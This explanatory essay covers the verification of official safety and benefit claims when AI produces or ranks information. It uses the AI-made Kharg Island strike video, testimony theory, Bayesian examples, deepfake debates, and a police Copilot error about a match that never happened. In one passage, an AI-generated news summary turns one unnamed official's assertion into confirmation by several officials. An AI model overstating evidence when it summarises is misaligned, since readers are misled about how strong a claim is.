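# Checking official claims of safety and benefit when information is made by machines

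## What goes wrong when official information is made by machines?

An official statement is a claim made by, or in the name of, a body that has public authority or sole access to the facts. Examples include an evacuation order, a ministry's count of the households that have received flood relief, and an AI company's report on the safety of its own model. People depend on these statements because they mostly cannot check the facts themselves. A family living below a dam has no instruments inside the dam wall, and a person waiting for a relief payment can see only their own bank account.

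Officials made false statements long before computers existed, and journalists, auditors and courts are experienced at catching them. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, software has come to handle communication between officials and the public in more places. *Machine-authored* information is text, images, sound or video that an AI system wholly or largely produced. *Machine-directed* information is anything that an automated system chose, ranked or delivered to people, whoever wrote it. A press release that a civil servant wrote without AI is machine-directed once a social network's ranking software shows it to some users and not others.

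### The Kharg Island post

On Sunday 30 August 2026 US President Donald Trump posted a video of huge explosions on Truth Social, his social network, with the caption "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!! President DJT". Kharg is an Iranian island in the Gulf. It handled 90% of Iran's oil exports before the war that the United States and Israel launched on 28 February, and about 8,000 people live there, according to Truthout's *Trump Shares AI Video, Appearing to Falsely Claim US Bombed Iran's Kharg* (2026). An attack that night was believable because hours earlier US forces had hit two launchers on Larak, another Iranian island about 660 km to the east, and Iran had fired missiles at two US bases in Jordan. This was the two countries' first exchange of direct attacks in a month.

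Reuters could not at first tell whether the post was a threat or a sign that an attack was under way (Stewart and Lawder, 2026, *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'*). Several hours later, it still had no evidence of an attack. The White House and the Defense Department had not answered questions outside office hours, and Iranian media had not reacted. Reuters ran the clip through software that detects AI-manipulated imagery and concluded that the clip was most likely synthetic.

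That result was useful, but it was evidence only about the pictures. A government can bomb an island and announce it with a made-up video, or attach real footage of one raid to a false claim about another. To find out whether Kharg was burning, an outsider needed some evidence from the island itself.

The evidence available to check the claim was weak. PortNews, in *Trump claims Iran's main oil export hub on Kharg is being destroyed*, checked announcements from the Iranian Oil Terminals Company, which runs the terminal. The company had announced no attack by 31 August, and its latest items about Kharg were from 29 August, but a company under bombardment may not keep its news page up to date. Brent crude rose 2.8% to $90.60 a barrel, but PortNews attributed the rise to the renewed fighting, which would have moved prices whether or not Kharg had been hit. Ship-tracking data was also incomplete,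 because some vessels further down the Gulf, in the Strait of Hormuz, had switched off their transponders to avoid attack.

People with access to the facts then contradicted the post. Hamid Bovard, chief executive of the state-run National Iranian Oil Company, called it "laughable" and said that Kharg was calm and oil operations were continuing, as reported in The Straits Times' *Iran dismisses Trump's post of attack on key energy hub of Kharg*. A US official then told reporters that the military had not targeted Kharg in its overnight strikes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump was sending message to Iran with Kharg Island post, says Vance*. In the same story, Vice President JD Vance said that the president "likes to switch it up on social media a little bit" and was sending the Iranians a message. Later that day, Hafezi and Lawder (2026) reported without qualification in *Trump vows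 to hit Iran hard after first exchanges of fire* that AI had generated the videos, of which they now counted two, and that no such attack took place.

Bovard's statement alone should not have counted for much, because Iran had an obvious reason to play down damage to its main source of income. The US official was unnamed but was contradicting their own president, which people don't do lightly. The two also belonged to governments at war with each other, which had little reason to coordinate a story. Together, the statements are fairly convincing, but they are all testimony. The public learned that one official statement was false because other officials contradicted it. If both sides had preferred to keep quiet, a reader in Athens or Mumbai would have had little to go on beyond an out-of-date news page and the absence of a pillar of smoke.

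The Straits Times, The Korea Times, the Indian site ThePrint and the Emirati daily Al Bayan all ran Reuters copy of the story, so a reader who checked all four was still relying on one agency. The versions also left different impressions. ThePrint's headline ended with the lack of evidence for an attack. The text of The Korea Times' *Trump says Iran's Kharg is being 'blown to smithereens'* (2026) opened with the claim in Trump's words and mentioned the lack of evidence in its second sentence.

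Vance added that Trump, by his own account, does not use social media to announce military operations. Readers could not dismiss the post on that basis, because Trump had used Truth Social on 13 March to announce a real raid on the same island. Townhall's *Trump Says U.S. Has 'Obliterated' Every Military Target on Kharg Island* (2026) records that announcement. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, released footage and said the raid had hit more than 90 military sites, according to NDTV's *US Bombing Raids Hit Iran's Kharg Island, Trump Says Military Targets 'Obliterated'*.

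Between March and August, the account also posted pictures of attacks that never happened. In May, Trump shared an AI-made image of a US warship shooting down an Iranian aircraft with a laser, which IBTimes UK covered in *'Bing. Bing. Gone.' Trump Shares AI Laser Attack Images on Iran*. In July, during a pause in US attacks, he shared an AI-made picture titled "Strike on Kharg", which Hannity Staff covered in *Trump Posts "Strike on Kharg" Image Targeting Iran's Oil Lifeline* (2026). By late August, a follower had seen the account post about one real strike on Kharg and at least two imaginary attacks. Taking the posts literally was right in March but wrong in August, so a follower could neither trust them all nor ignore them all.

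### Origin, truth and time

When people ask whether a message is "real", they tend to combine three questions that are better kept separate: whether the claimed source issued it, whether it is true, and whether the reader can find out in time to act.

*Provenance* is the record of who made a message, with what tool, and how anyone changed it afterwards. It was easy to establish for the Kharg post. A copy circulating on X might have been a hoax, so Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced the post to Trump's own Truth Social account. Three commercial detection tools also rated the video as likely AI-made. A watermark in the video or a digital signature on the post would have led to the same correct answer faster, but it would not have told readers anything about the island.

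*Verification* means finding out whether a claim is true by using evidence that does not depend on the claimant's word. Provenance can help, since a reader who knows who is speaking can consider that speaker's record and motives. But confirming a message's origin does not establish that it is true, and an anonymous message can be true. In the Kharg case, the message was false even though the president posted the video himself. Much public discussion of deepfakes (synthetic media that imitate real people or events) concerns a different problem, in which impostors counterfeit an official's voice or letterhead.

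The explanation also took time to arrive. A Bluesky repost of the video, embedded in Truthout's story, is timestamped 02:23 UTC on 31 August. Al Bayan's *فانس* (2026), a Reuters report of Vance's explanation, went online at 15:46 UTC. That is a bit over thirteen hours between the earliest timestamped copy and an explanation from the White House, though Bovard and the unnamed official may have spoken somewhat sooner. Thirteen hours is a long time for an oil trader. Tehran had promised to retaliate against Gulf states if the United States hit its oil facilities, and for an Iranian commander deciding whether to do so, or for somebody with relatives on Kharg, an answer after thirteen hours would be too late to be useful.

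Even a genuine, accurate warning can fail if it doesn't reach people in time. On the same day in March as the real raid on Kharg, the Israeli military posted a warning in Farsi telling people to clear an area of central Tehran where thousands had gathered for a rally. An explosion shook the square shortly afterwards. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Trump says U.S. bombed military sites on an island* (2026) that few Iranians would have seen the warning because the authorities had shut down almost the entire internet. Work on fakes or detection software would not have solved this problem. There were no reports of casualties.

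Within six days of a presidential announcement of an attack that had not happened, there was an apparent attack at Kharg Island with no prompt American announcement. People in the area heard several explosions on the morning of Saturday 5 September. The semi-official Fars agency said that no "official and accurate information" about the cause was available yet, according to The National's *Explosions near Iran's Kharg Island raise fears of escalation in US war* (2026). Iranian state broadcasting then reported that four US missiles had struck a tanker at the island's anchorage. Washington did not immediately confirm this, and Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, according to Cyprus Mail's *Iranian tanker hit by US attack near Kharg Island* (2026).

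### Safety and benefit, error and deceit

Two kinds of official claim matter most to the people they affect. A claim of safety is that a danger is absent, over or under control, and a claim of benefit is that aid, money or care is reaching the people it is meant for.

The same week, Trump said that all mines had been detonated or removed from the international waters of the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran denied it. A few days later Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that a supertanker had caught fire after striking two mines in the south of the strait, and the US military denied that. A ship's captain deciding whether to risk the crew's lives had two contradictory official accounts, both from belligerents, and could test them only by sailing. As far as anyone has reported, AI had no part in this exchange. It is a useful baseline because much of what goes wrong with official information would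 go wrong in the same way if people wrote every word.

False claims of benefit are harder to notice than false claims of safety. Suppose a ministry announces that emergency grants have reached 40,000 families, but 15,000 of them got nothing. Each family knows only about its own grant and perhaps its neighbours', so those who got nothing each assume that their own paperwork went astray. The false claim can stand for years, until somebody adds up the individual cases. A single event, such as an explosion or a ship fire, often exposes a false claim of safety, so checking the two kinds of claim takes different tools.

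The other distinction is between error and deceit, and the Kharg post shows how hard it is to draw from outside. Truthout noted that it was unclear whether Trump believed the video was real, or believed that an attack had taken place. The post was an error if he did, and deceit if he knew better and wanted people to believe it. Vance's account gives a third explanation, that the post was a threat worded as a news report and never meant as a statement of fact. The published record doesn't rule out any of the three, but Vance spoke afterwards and had good reason to choose the most flattering one.

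Whether a false statement is an honest mistake or a deliberate deception affects how to respond to it. Better information corrects a mistake, but a source that intends to mislead will evade any check it controls. The difference matters much less to a reader in the first few hours, because a false report does the same damage either way. AI complicates the distinction slightly. On the usual understanding, a language model that produces a made-up figure has no intent to deceive, but an official who publishes the figure without checking it has still made a choice. Calling that an honest mistake seems a little generous when the official had good reason to expect such errors and no procedure for catching them.

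The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that sorts AI-related events into "incidents", in which harm occurred, and "hazards", in which it plausibly could have. *AI-Generated Video of False Military Attack on Iran's Kharg Island*, an entry in the monitor, classes the video posted on a president's account as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm. That seems right on the evidence. The entry carries a label stating that its summary and reasoning are AI-generated, and a disclaimer that they do not represent the OECD's official views.

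### How much of the information comes from machines?

The most relevant measurement of AI use in official writing comes from Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues, who studied consumer complaints, corporate press releases, job postings and United Nations press releases. Their study appeared in the journal *Patterns* in October 2025. According to the accompanying announcement, which Open Forum reprinted as *Prompt for press release*, the average share of AI-assisted text was 17%. The estimate for corporate press releases was up to 24% by late 2024, and for UN press releases it was nearly 14%.

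The method does not try to say which documents are AI-assisted. It estimates a proportion for a whole body of text at once, and it works from word frequencies. Chatbots favour certain words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "pivotal" turns up in 1% of sentences by people and 5% of sentences by a chatbot, and that it turns up in 2% of the sentences in this year's press releases. If the releases are a mixture, with a share α from the chatbot, then

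0.01 × (1 − α) + 0.05 × α = 0.02,

which gives α = 0.25, or a quarter of the sentences. The researchers do this with a large vocabulary instead of a single word. They take human word frequencies from texts written before ChatGPT's release, get AI frequencies by having a language model produce comparable texts, and then find the value of α that makes the observed corpus most probable:

maximise over α the sum, across all sentences x, of log[(1 − α) P(x) + α Q(x)],

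where P(x) is the probability of the sentence under the human word frequencies and Q(x) its probability under the AI ones. Averaging over hundreds of thousands of sentences cancels much of the noise that makes detectors so unreliable on a single page. Some of the same researchers made a similar population-level estimate for science: Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, worked through 1,121,912 preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024.

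The approach will undercount if writers heavily edit a chatbot's draft, or if newer models write differently from the one that supplied the reference text. It will overcount if people have picked up chatbots' vocabulary in their own writing. The team's estimates rose steeply after ChatGPT's release, then levelled off during 2024. The researchers acknowledged that the levelling off could mean either that adoption had stalled or that the models' writing had become harder to detect. The announcement predicts that the share will keep rising.

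The estimate covers text that a model *generated or modified*. A UN press release counts toward the 14% whether a press officer wrote it in a third language and asked a chatbot to tidy the grammar, or asked the chatbot to write the whole release from three bullet points. Only the second release is machine-authored in the sense adopted above, so 14% is better read as an estimate of AI's involvement than of its authorship. Neither figure measures how much of the text was true.

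Estimates for the web as a whole are higher and less reliable. The marketing firm Graphite used a commercial AI detector to classify 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. By its count, newly published AI-written articles overtook human-written ones in November 2024 and then stayed at about half of the total into the spring of 2025. This result depends entirely on one detector. Graphite also found that a large majority of the articles ranking in Google's search results were written by humans, which suggests that much of the machine-written half is filler that few people see.

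For its 2025 report on digital news, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford, surveyed nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets about how they get news. About 7% used a chatbot for news at least once a week, as did 15% of those under 25. Far more people got news from social media and video networks, where ranking software typically picks what appears. In the US, 54% did so in a given week, slightly more than got news from television. Both the survey and Graphite's count are now over a year old, so the shares may have changed a good deal since, most likely upwards.

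The phrase "dominated by machines" is defensible for the delivery of official information, at least in the United States, where ranked feeds had become the most common route to news by 2025. For new articles on the open web, it is arguable if one counts pages and doubtful if one counts readers. The evidence does not support it for the text of official statements. The nearest measurement, which covers press releases from the UN rather than a national government, found AI involved in about a seventh of the text as of late 2024. Only a minority of people regularly got news from chatbots in 2025.

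These shares don't show how a statement changes on its way to the reader, which may matter more. The Kharg coverage gives a small example. The Straits Times put a short summary, labelled "AI generated", above its Reuters story about Vance. In the story, "a US official said" that the military had not targeted the island, but in the summary, "US officials confirmed" it, which turned one unnamed person's assertion into a confirmation by several. The conclusion happened to be correct, so the change did no harm, but a reader who stopped at the summary would have thought the evidence stronger than it was. ThePrint carried a notice that its version of the Reuters report was "auto generated" from the agency's feed. In that case automation served the public by passing on, intact, a careful human account of what nobody yet knew.

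## When is a statement that something is safe evidence that it is?

For the first several hours after the Kharg post, almost everything readers outside the Gulf could learn about the island came from what other people said. Philosophers call this *testimony*, and they have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what entitles a person to rely on it. One camp holds that listeners need reason to think a speaker is reliable before believing them, and the other that listeners may believe what people say unless something counts against it. The two camps would give different advice to a family that hears "the dam is safe," but for both it matters whether the speaker is a person or software.

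### Track records and default trust

The demand for grounds goes back to David Hume's "Of Miracles" (1748). Hume saw no built-in connection between someone saying something and it being true. He thought people trust witnesses because, in their experience, reports usually match the facts, and that each kind of report deserves as much trust as its record has earned. He explained the usual match by saying that human memory is fairly reliable, people mostly incline towards the truth, and they feel shame when caught lying. He advised suspicion when witnesses are few, contradict one another, have an interest in what they claim, or insist too forcefully, with "too violent asseverations". The three exclamation marks in Trump's caption may be an example of such insistence.

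Hume's rule for extraordinary claims was to ask whether it would be stranger for the event to have happened or for the witness to be lying or mistaken. The rule works well for judging reports of miracles but less well for warnings. Hume's example was an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe the first reports of it. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", although he was wrong. People in a town that has not flooded in living memory are in the prince's position when an agency tells them to leave. If they follow Hume's rule, they will ask for stronger evidence just when they have little time to get any.

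Thomas Reid argued in *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people begin by trusting what they are told and learn from experience to trust less. If trust came from experience, he reasoned, small children would be the most suspicious people, but they believe nearly everything. Reid concluded that human nature contains two matching dispositions, to say what one thinks and to believe what one hears. He called them the principles of veracity and of credulity, wording that *The Philosophy of Reid* preserves. He estimated that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, because people need a motive to lie but not to tell the truth. He also argued that most people could not find reasons to believe even a thousandth of what others tell them, so anyone who waited for reasons would learn almost nothing.

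The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two objections to Hume's side that C. A. J. Coady raised in 1992, when he renewed the defense of default trust. First, nobody has time to check more than a small fraction of what they have heard about history or medicine against the facts. Second, people who try to check usually end up comparing one person's report with another's, which assumes the reliability they set out to establish.

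The standard complaint against default trust is that it permits gullibility. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens. In what appears to be English, it says that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the notebook, but no reason to trust it either, since nobody knows whether these aliens tell the truth, write fiction or mean by "tiger" what humans mean.

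A reader of machine-written text is in a similar position, though with more evidence available. Reid's case for trusting testimony by default depends on the fact that lying takes people more effort than telling the truth. A language model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, and with no more effort. Many models answer most everyday questions correctly, but people know this from checking the answers, which is the kind of evidence Hume thought trust should rest on.

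Hume's account carries over more easily because it never required the speaker to have a conscience. Sailors trust a barometer because its readings have matched the weather, even though it has no inclination to truth. Shame is no longer a reason to trust the statement, unless the agency that publishes it would be ashamed if it were false. But the account does require the source to stay the same. When an agency replaces its language model, part of its record no longer counts as evidence, and the public may never hear about the change.

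The two camps are closer in practice than their slogans suggest. Coady's objections are strongest against the demand for evidence that testimony *in general* is reliable, but many of Hume's modern followers ask only for evidence about a particular speaker, on a particular subject and occasion. Emmanuel Smith objects to default trust on the ground that nobody forms a belief from say-so alone, because memories and background beliefs always contribute. Reid himself thought that testimony's own authority was slight compared with the authority it gains when it comes from many disinterested witnesses who could not have colluded.

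The encyclopedia also describes a compromise in which the listener needs only modest reasons to believe the speaker, but the speaker must actually be reliable. This seems to fit the family below the dam. They are not at fault for believing the inspectorate, and if the inspectorate is careless, that is its own failure.

### How far one statement should move a listener

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after an eighteenth-century clergyman, gives the size of the effect that a statement should have. Take 1,000 towns below dams, and suppose that 100 of the dams are dangerous, so that the danger to any one town starts at 10%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) An inspection agency says "safe" about 95% of the sound dams. Through missed cracks or wishful thinking, it also says "safe" about 20% of the dangerous ones. So 855 towns with sound dams hear "safe", and so do 20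 towns with dangerous dams. Of the 875 towns that hear the all-clear, 20 are in danger, which is about 2.3%. In symbols:

P(danger | "safe") = P("safe" | danger) × P(danger) / P("safe") = 0.20 × 0.10 / 0.875 ≈ 0.023.

A shortcut is to multiply the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the statement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, so hearing "safe" raises the odds that a dam is sound from 9:1 to about 43:1. The table applies the same calculation to other speakers.

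| What the town hears | Likelihood ratio | Danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 10% |
| "Safe" from the agency described above | 4.75 | 2.3% |
| "Safe" from an agency that says so 95% of the time whatever the facts | 1 | 10% |
| "Safe" on a channel where half the messages are fabrications that always say "safe" | 1.6 | 6.4% |
| "Safe" from two independent agencies of the first kind | 22.6 | 0.5% |
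| "Safe" from the first agency and from another that copies it | 4.75 | 2.3% |
| "Safe" from the first agency and from another that copies it half the time | 7.7 | 1.4% |

If nine dams in ten are sound, an agency that calls every dam safe will be right about nine times in ten. Its statements are still not evidence that a dam is safe, because it would say the same about a dam that was about to fail. Critics of official reassurance often look for false statements, but this agency might go years without making one that anybody notices.

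The row on fabrications averages the figures for genuine and fake messages. If the dam is sound, a reader sees "safe" in 95% of the genuine messages and all of the fake ones, or 97.5% overall. If it is dangerous, the figures are 20% and 100%, or 60% overall. The ratio is 0.975 / 0.60, or about 1.6. A digital signature that let readers discard the fabrications would bring the probability of danger back down to 2.3%, but no lower, because the agency's own mistakes would remain.

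Fabricated all-clears don't weaken warnings as evidence, because any warning that reaches a reader must still be genuine. When this agency declines to say "safe", the probability of danger still rises from 10% to 64%. Fabricated alarms make real alarms weaker evidence but leave all-clears as informative as before. People who rely on a channel that carries fabrications therefore need to know whether the fabrications tend to be all-clears or alarms, as well as how many there are.

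The residents' earlier estimate of the danger matters as much as who gives the all-clear. If they have seen water seeping through the dam wall and put the danger at 50%, the same all-clear lowers it only to about 17%. Whether they should then leave depends on the stakes. If being caught in a flood would be a hundred times as bad as a week away from home, they should leave whenever the danger is above 1%. On the original figures, it would take two independent all-clears to justify staying.

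### Choosing between speakers who disagree

Iran and the United States contradicted each other about mines in the Strait of Hormuz. A ship's captain who hears both claims cannot believe both, so default trust does not help. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments by third parties (including the bodies that award credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

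A more basic check, which comes before any of these, is whether the speaker was in a position to know. Goldman imagines a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. The descriptions seem believable until he opens his eyes and finds that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A chatbot that describes the condition of a dam without access to the instruments is in the same position as that speaker, however well it uses engineering terms.

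Even before chatbots, arguments were weak evidence for novices, who mostly cannot judge the technical premises. Goldman suggested that novices might credit an expert who answers every objection with greater expertise than one who leaves some unanswered. He warned against relying on quickness and polish, which coached witnesses can acquire without knowing any more. That warning matters much more now that anyone can use a chatbot to get a fluent reply to every objection within seconds. The evidence that remains is the part of an argument that the listener can check, such as a published water level that a resident can compare with the mark on the bridge.

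Credentials also still count as evidence, but only people and institutions hold them, not language models. An engineer can lose a licence over a negligent report. However, the public can't tell from a signature whether the engineer read a machine-written report before signing it.

To show why a source's interests matter, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. When a language model writes the statement, the question of interests applies to the people who chose the model and wrote its instructions, often out of the public's sight. Their interests are easy to overlook because the model itself has no shares in the company.

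Agreement is the source that machines change most. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, and yet a thousand of them together are no better evidence than he is alone. For two agencies, with A standing for "the first agency says the dam is safe" and B for "the second agency says so", the combined likelihood ratio is

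[P(A | safe) / P(A | danger)] × [P(B | safe and A) / P(B | danger and A)].

The first bracket is the 4.75 from before. The second shows how much the second agency's statement adds. If the second agency always repeats the first, both probabilities in its bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and the town learns nothing new. The bracket also equals 1 if the second agency repeats the first only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as it is equally likely to do so whether the first is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

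*Correlated error* occurs when several sources are wrong together because they share data, a model or an origin. Two agencies that have never been in contact will both miss the same crack if they read the same broken gauge. The four news sites that ran Reuters copy about Kharg shared an origin, so they counted as one source. Three ministries that put the same inspection files through the same language model might be little better than one, even if their statements have no sentence in common. Chatbots from rival companies may also share some errors. Different wording used to be a rough sign that people had reached a conclusion separately, but a model can now produce as many wordings as anyone asks for.

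The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a listener may assume that experts reach their views independently. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often share influences. His caution seems right for machines too, and anyone who claims that two systems are independent should have to show it. The denials about Kharg came from opposite sides of a war, which came close to showing that they were independent.

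Goldman thought a novice's best evidence might be experts' track records. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it today, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. Experts whose predictions keep proving right earn the trust of people who don't understand how they make them.

This method is hard to apply to claims of safety. When a dam is sound, the agency that catches most dangerous dams says "safe" 95% of the time, and so does the agency that says "safe" 95% of the time whatever the dam's condition. Forty years of correct all-clears therefore cannot show which kind of agency a town has. Its response to a dangerous dam is better evidence. If it warns about the dam, the odds that it is the kind that catches most dangerous dams rise sixteenfold (80% against 5%), and if it says "safe",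 those odds fall by a factor of almost five. Dangerous dams are rare, and an agency may replace its software several times between one and the next. The record that matters is how the agency performed when something was wrong, including near misses and planted test cases, and agencies seldom present that record first.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) grants that Goldman had good reason to have novices assess the speakers instead of the issue, since experts have such an advantage over them on the issue. But it doubts that this reliably leads an unsure novice to a better-justified judgment. That may well be correct for a single reader with ten minutes and a phone. Goldman himself said only that the evidence is sometimes available, and an auditor or a newspaper is much more likely to get it than a family is.

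### What the speaker stands to gain

Officials choose what to say, so the share of dangerous dams that the agency calls safe depends partly on what they want listeners to do. So far, we have treated that share as fixed at 20%, like the error rate of a thermometer.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this problem in 1982. A sender knows the facts and a receiver does not. The sender can say anything without penalty but cannot prove it, so economists call the messages *cheap talk*. Suppose the sender is an official, the receiver is the public, and the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants a response that matches the danger, and the official wants one that is weaker by a fixed amount *b*, perhaps because evacuations are expensive. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual response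 and the one it wants.

Precise statements cannot stay credible in this situation. If people believed the official's number, the official would understate the danger by *b*. People would learn to add *b* back, and the official would then understate it further. Vaguer statements can stay credible. When *b* is 0.1, for example, the official can credibly call any danger below 0.7 "low" and any danger above it "high". People who hear "low" prepare for the average of that range, 0.35, and people who hear "high" prepare for 0.85. At a danger of exactly 0.7, the official would like a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so either message is equally good. The official prefers the response to "low" below that point and the response to "high" above it, and so has no reason to send the wrong message.

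When the bias is a tenth of the scale, "the risk is low" covers seven tenths of all possible dangers. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no message carries any information, and "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 1. Official reassurances may therefore be vague because listeners wouldn't believe more precise ones, as well as because press officers habitually write that way. Software that turns "low risk" into a confident paragraph with a precise figure adds no information unless the figure comes from a source the official cannot influence.

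Real officials are more reliable than the model predicts when they have something to lose by lying. Hume wanted witnesses with a reputation to lose, testifying about events so public that a lie would certainly come out. Elections, perjury laws and inquiries also make false statements riskier for officials. Machine authorship may reduce that risk, because the software faces no penalty and an official who can blame it for a false all-clear may face a smaller one.

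The result is quite different when claims can be proved. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, studied sellers who can withhold facts about their goods but cannot misstate them, because buyers can check any claim. Suppose inspectors grade dams from 1 (worst) to 5, all grades are equally common, and each operator knows its grade and can either publish the certificate or stay silent. If the public assumed that a silent operator had an average dam, grade 3, operators with a 4 or 5 would publish. Silent operators would then have grades from 1 to 3, averaging 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. The 2s would then publish to avoid being taken for 1s. In the end, every operator except those with the worst grade discloses, though no law requires it, and the public can infer that a silent operator's dam is a 1.

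Each step depends on proof being available and easy to provide. Suppose that publishing a certificate hurts an operator as much as losing 1.2 grades of public esteem, because the certificate reveals trade secrets or requires an expensive audit. The 4s and 5s still publish. A 3 would gain only one grade by publishing, so it stays silent along with the 1s and 2s, and silence no longer shows that an operator is a 1.

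Doubt about whether any proof exists also protects bad operators. If half the dams have never been inspected, and the public cannot tell which, an operator's silence might mean only that it has no certificate. The public would then rate a silent dam at about 2.6 on the same scale, and operators with a 1 or a 2 could stay silent and pass as uninspected. Washington's silence on the night of the Kharg post was similarly ambiguous, because readers could not tell whether the Pentagon was hiding something or had nobody on duty.

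Sometimes proof is impossible. A photograph can show a crack, but no photograph can show that a dam has no cracks anywhere. The most an agency can do is show that it looked properly and found nothing. The argument about silence also fails if operators can publish false certificates. If a convincing fake costs nothing to make, the operator of a grade 1 dam will publish a 5, so disclosure becomes cheap talk again and silence no longer reveals anything.

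### Do fakes destroy the value of recordings?

For most people, photographs and videos have been the easiest proof to get. A dispute over whether AI will soon make them unusable as proof grew very quickly. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes* quotes a count in which academic articles on deepfakes rose from three in 2018 to more than 250 in 2020.

Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argued that recordings support testimony even when nobody plays them. A minister who describes a meeting is under pressure to be honest because someone may have recorded it. If fakes make recordings worthless as evidence, this pressure disappears and ordinary testimony becomes less reliable. In the dam example, suppose that inspectors who no longer fear leaked footage start to call half of the dangerous dams safe, instead of 20%. The danger after an all-clear then rises from 2.3%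 to 5.5%, even though nobody has faked anything about this dam.

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis argued that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that recordings themselves carry. He used the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account, in which a signal carries information about an event to the extent that it changes the event's probability. Deepfakes make it more likely that a video of an event will turn up when the event never happened, so each video raises the event's probability by less.

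An example with invented numbers shows how much fakes weaken footage as evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dam has burst, and that footage of the flood appears 60% of the time if it has and 1% of the time if it hasn't. Seeing the footage raises the probability of a burst to 87%. If fakes push the 1% up to 10%, the same footage raises it only to 40%. Fakes hardly weaken missing footage as evidence that the dam is intact. When no video appears, the probability of a burst falls to 4.3% without fakes and 4.7% with them. People checking an all-clear are often looking for this absence, so easily made fakes hurt them less than they hurt people trying to prove a disaster. Missing footage is not evidence of safety where nobody can film or upload, as in Tehran in March, when the authorities had cut off the internet.

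Guilty people also benefit when footage becomes weaker evidence. A politician can dismiss a genuine and embarrassing video as a deepfake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the *liar's dividend*, according to Psyche's *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*.

*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief*, a Cardiff University blog post, goes further than Fallis. It draws on a well-known philosophical puzzle in which a driver looks at a real barn in a district full of barn façades. The driver's belief that it is a barn is true, but it could so easily have been false that many philosophers deny it counts as knowledge. The post suggests that viewers may soon be unable to gain knowledge from online video, even when the video is real. For someone deciding whether to evacuate, though, the probability of danger matters more than whether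 a belief counts as knowledge. If a video raises their estimate of the chance that a dam has burst from 10% to 40%, they have good reason to leave.

Joshua Habgood-Coote replied in 2023 that predictions of an "epistemic apocalypse" misunderstand why people trusted recordings. He argues that this trust rests largely on social norms about how people make, edit and share recordings, and on the people who enforce those norms. Photographers have manipulated pictures for about as long as photography has existed, and photographs remained useful. He therefore doubts that better detection technology is the main remedy. Tom Sorell had already made a narrower reply to Rini and Fallis in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (2022). He argued that deepfakes are not especially good at producing believable political misinformation, and that their power to do major harm is "highly conditional"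 in democracies with sophisticated mass media.

Sorell wrote before text-to-video generators were in ordinary use, so his point about believability probably holds up less well now than his point about the media. Even Reuters was unsure about the Kharg post at first, but its checks over the next few hours were the kind of protection Sorell had in mind. Readers in a country without a functioning press would have had less of that protection.

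The case for calm also has a weak point. If norms make recordings trustworthy, the damage depends on who breaks those norms and what consequences they face. When an anonymous prankster fakes an air raid, people learn to distrust anonymous accounts, and they lose little by doing so. When a head of state fakes one, people learn to distrust an account that sometimes carries warnings of real air raids.

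## What happens when authorities rely on machine-written text?

Officials also pass on machine-made falsehoods that they believe themselves. In one unusually well-documented case, the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. Police planning for a match normally look at what happened on earlier visits, so on 5 September an intelligence manager at West Midlands Police, the local force, used Microsoft Copilot, an AI search tool, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom. Copilot returned a match against the London club West Ham United that had never taken place.

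### From a search to an official document

British police divide command of large events among a gold commander, who sets the strategy, a silver commander, who plans the tactics, and bronze commanders, who run particular parts of the operation. Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, described in a letter to MPs how the result moved up this chain. The intelligence manager emailed it to the silver commander the same day. The silver commander noted it in his plan, and the manager presented it at the first gold meeting on 17 September. It then went into a document dated 23 October for Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the city council on safety at sports grounds.

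By then the group had already heard from the police and, on 16 October, recommended that Maccabi supporters should get no tickets. The council based its decision on that advice, as the home secretary told Parliament in a statement republished by Westminster Brief. The prime minister publicly called the decision wrong, and the group arranged to meet again on 24 October. Its chair asked the police for written evidence and said the group would use it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

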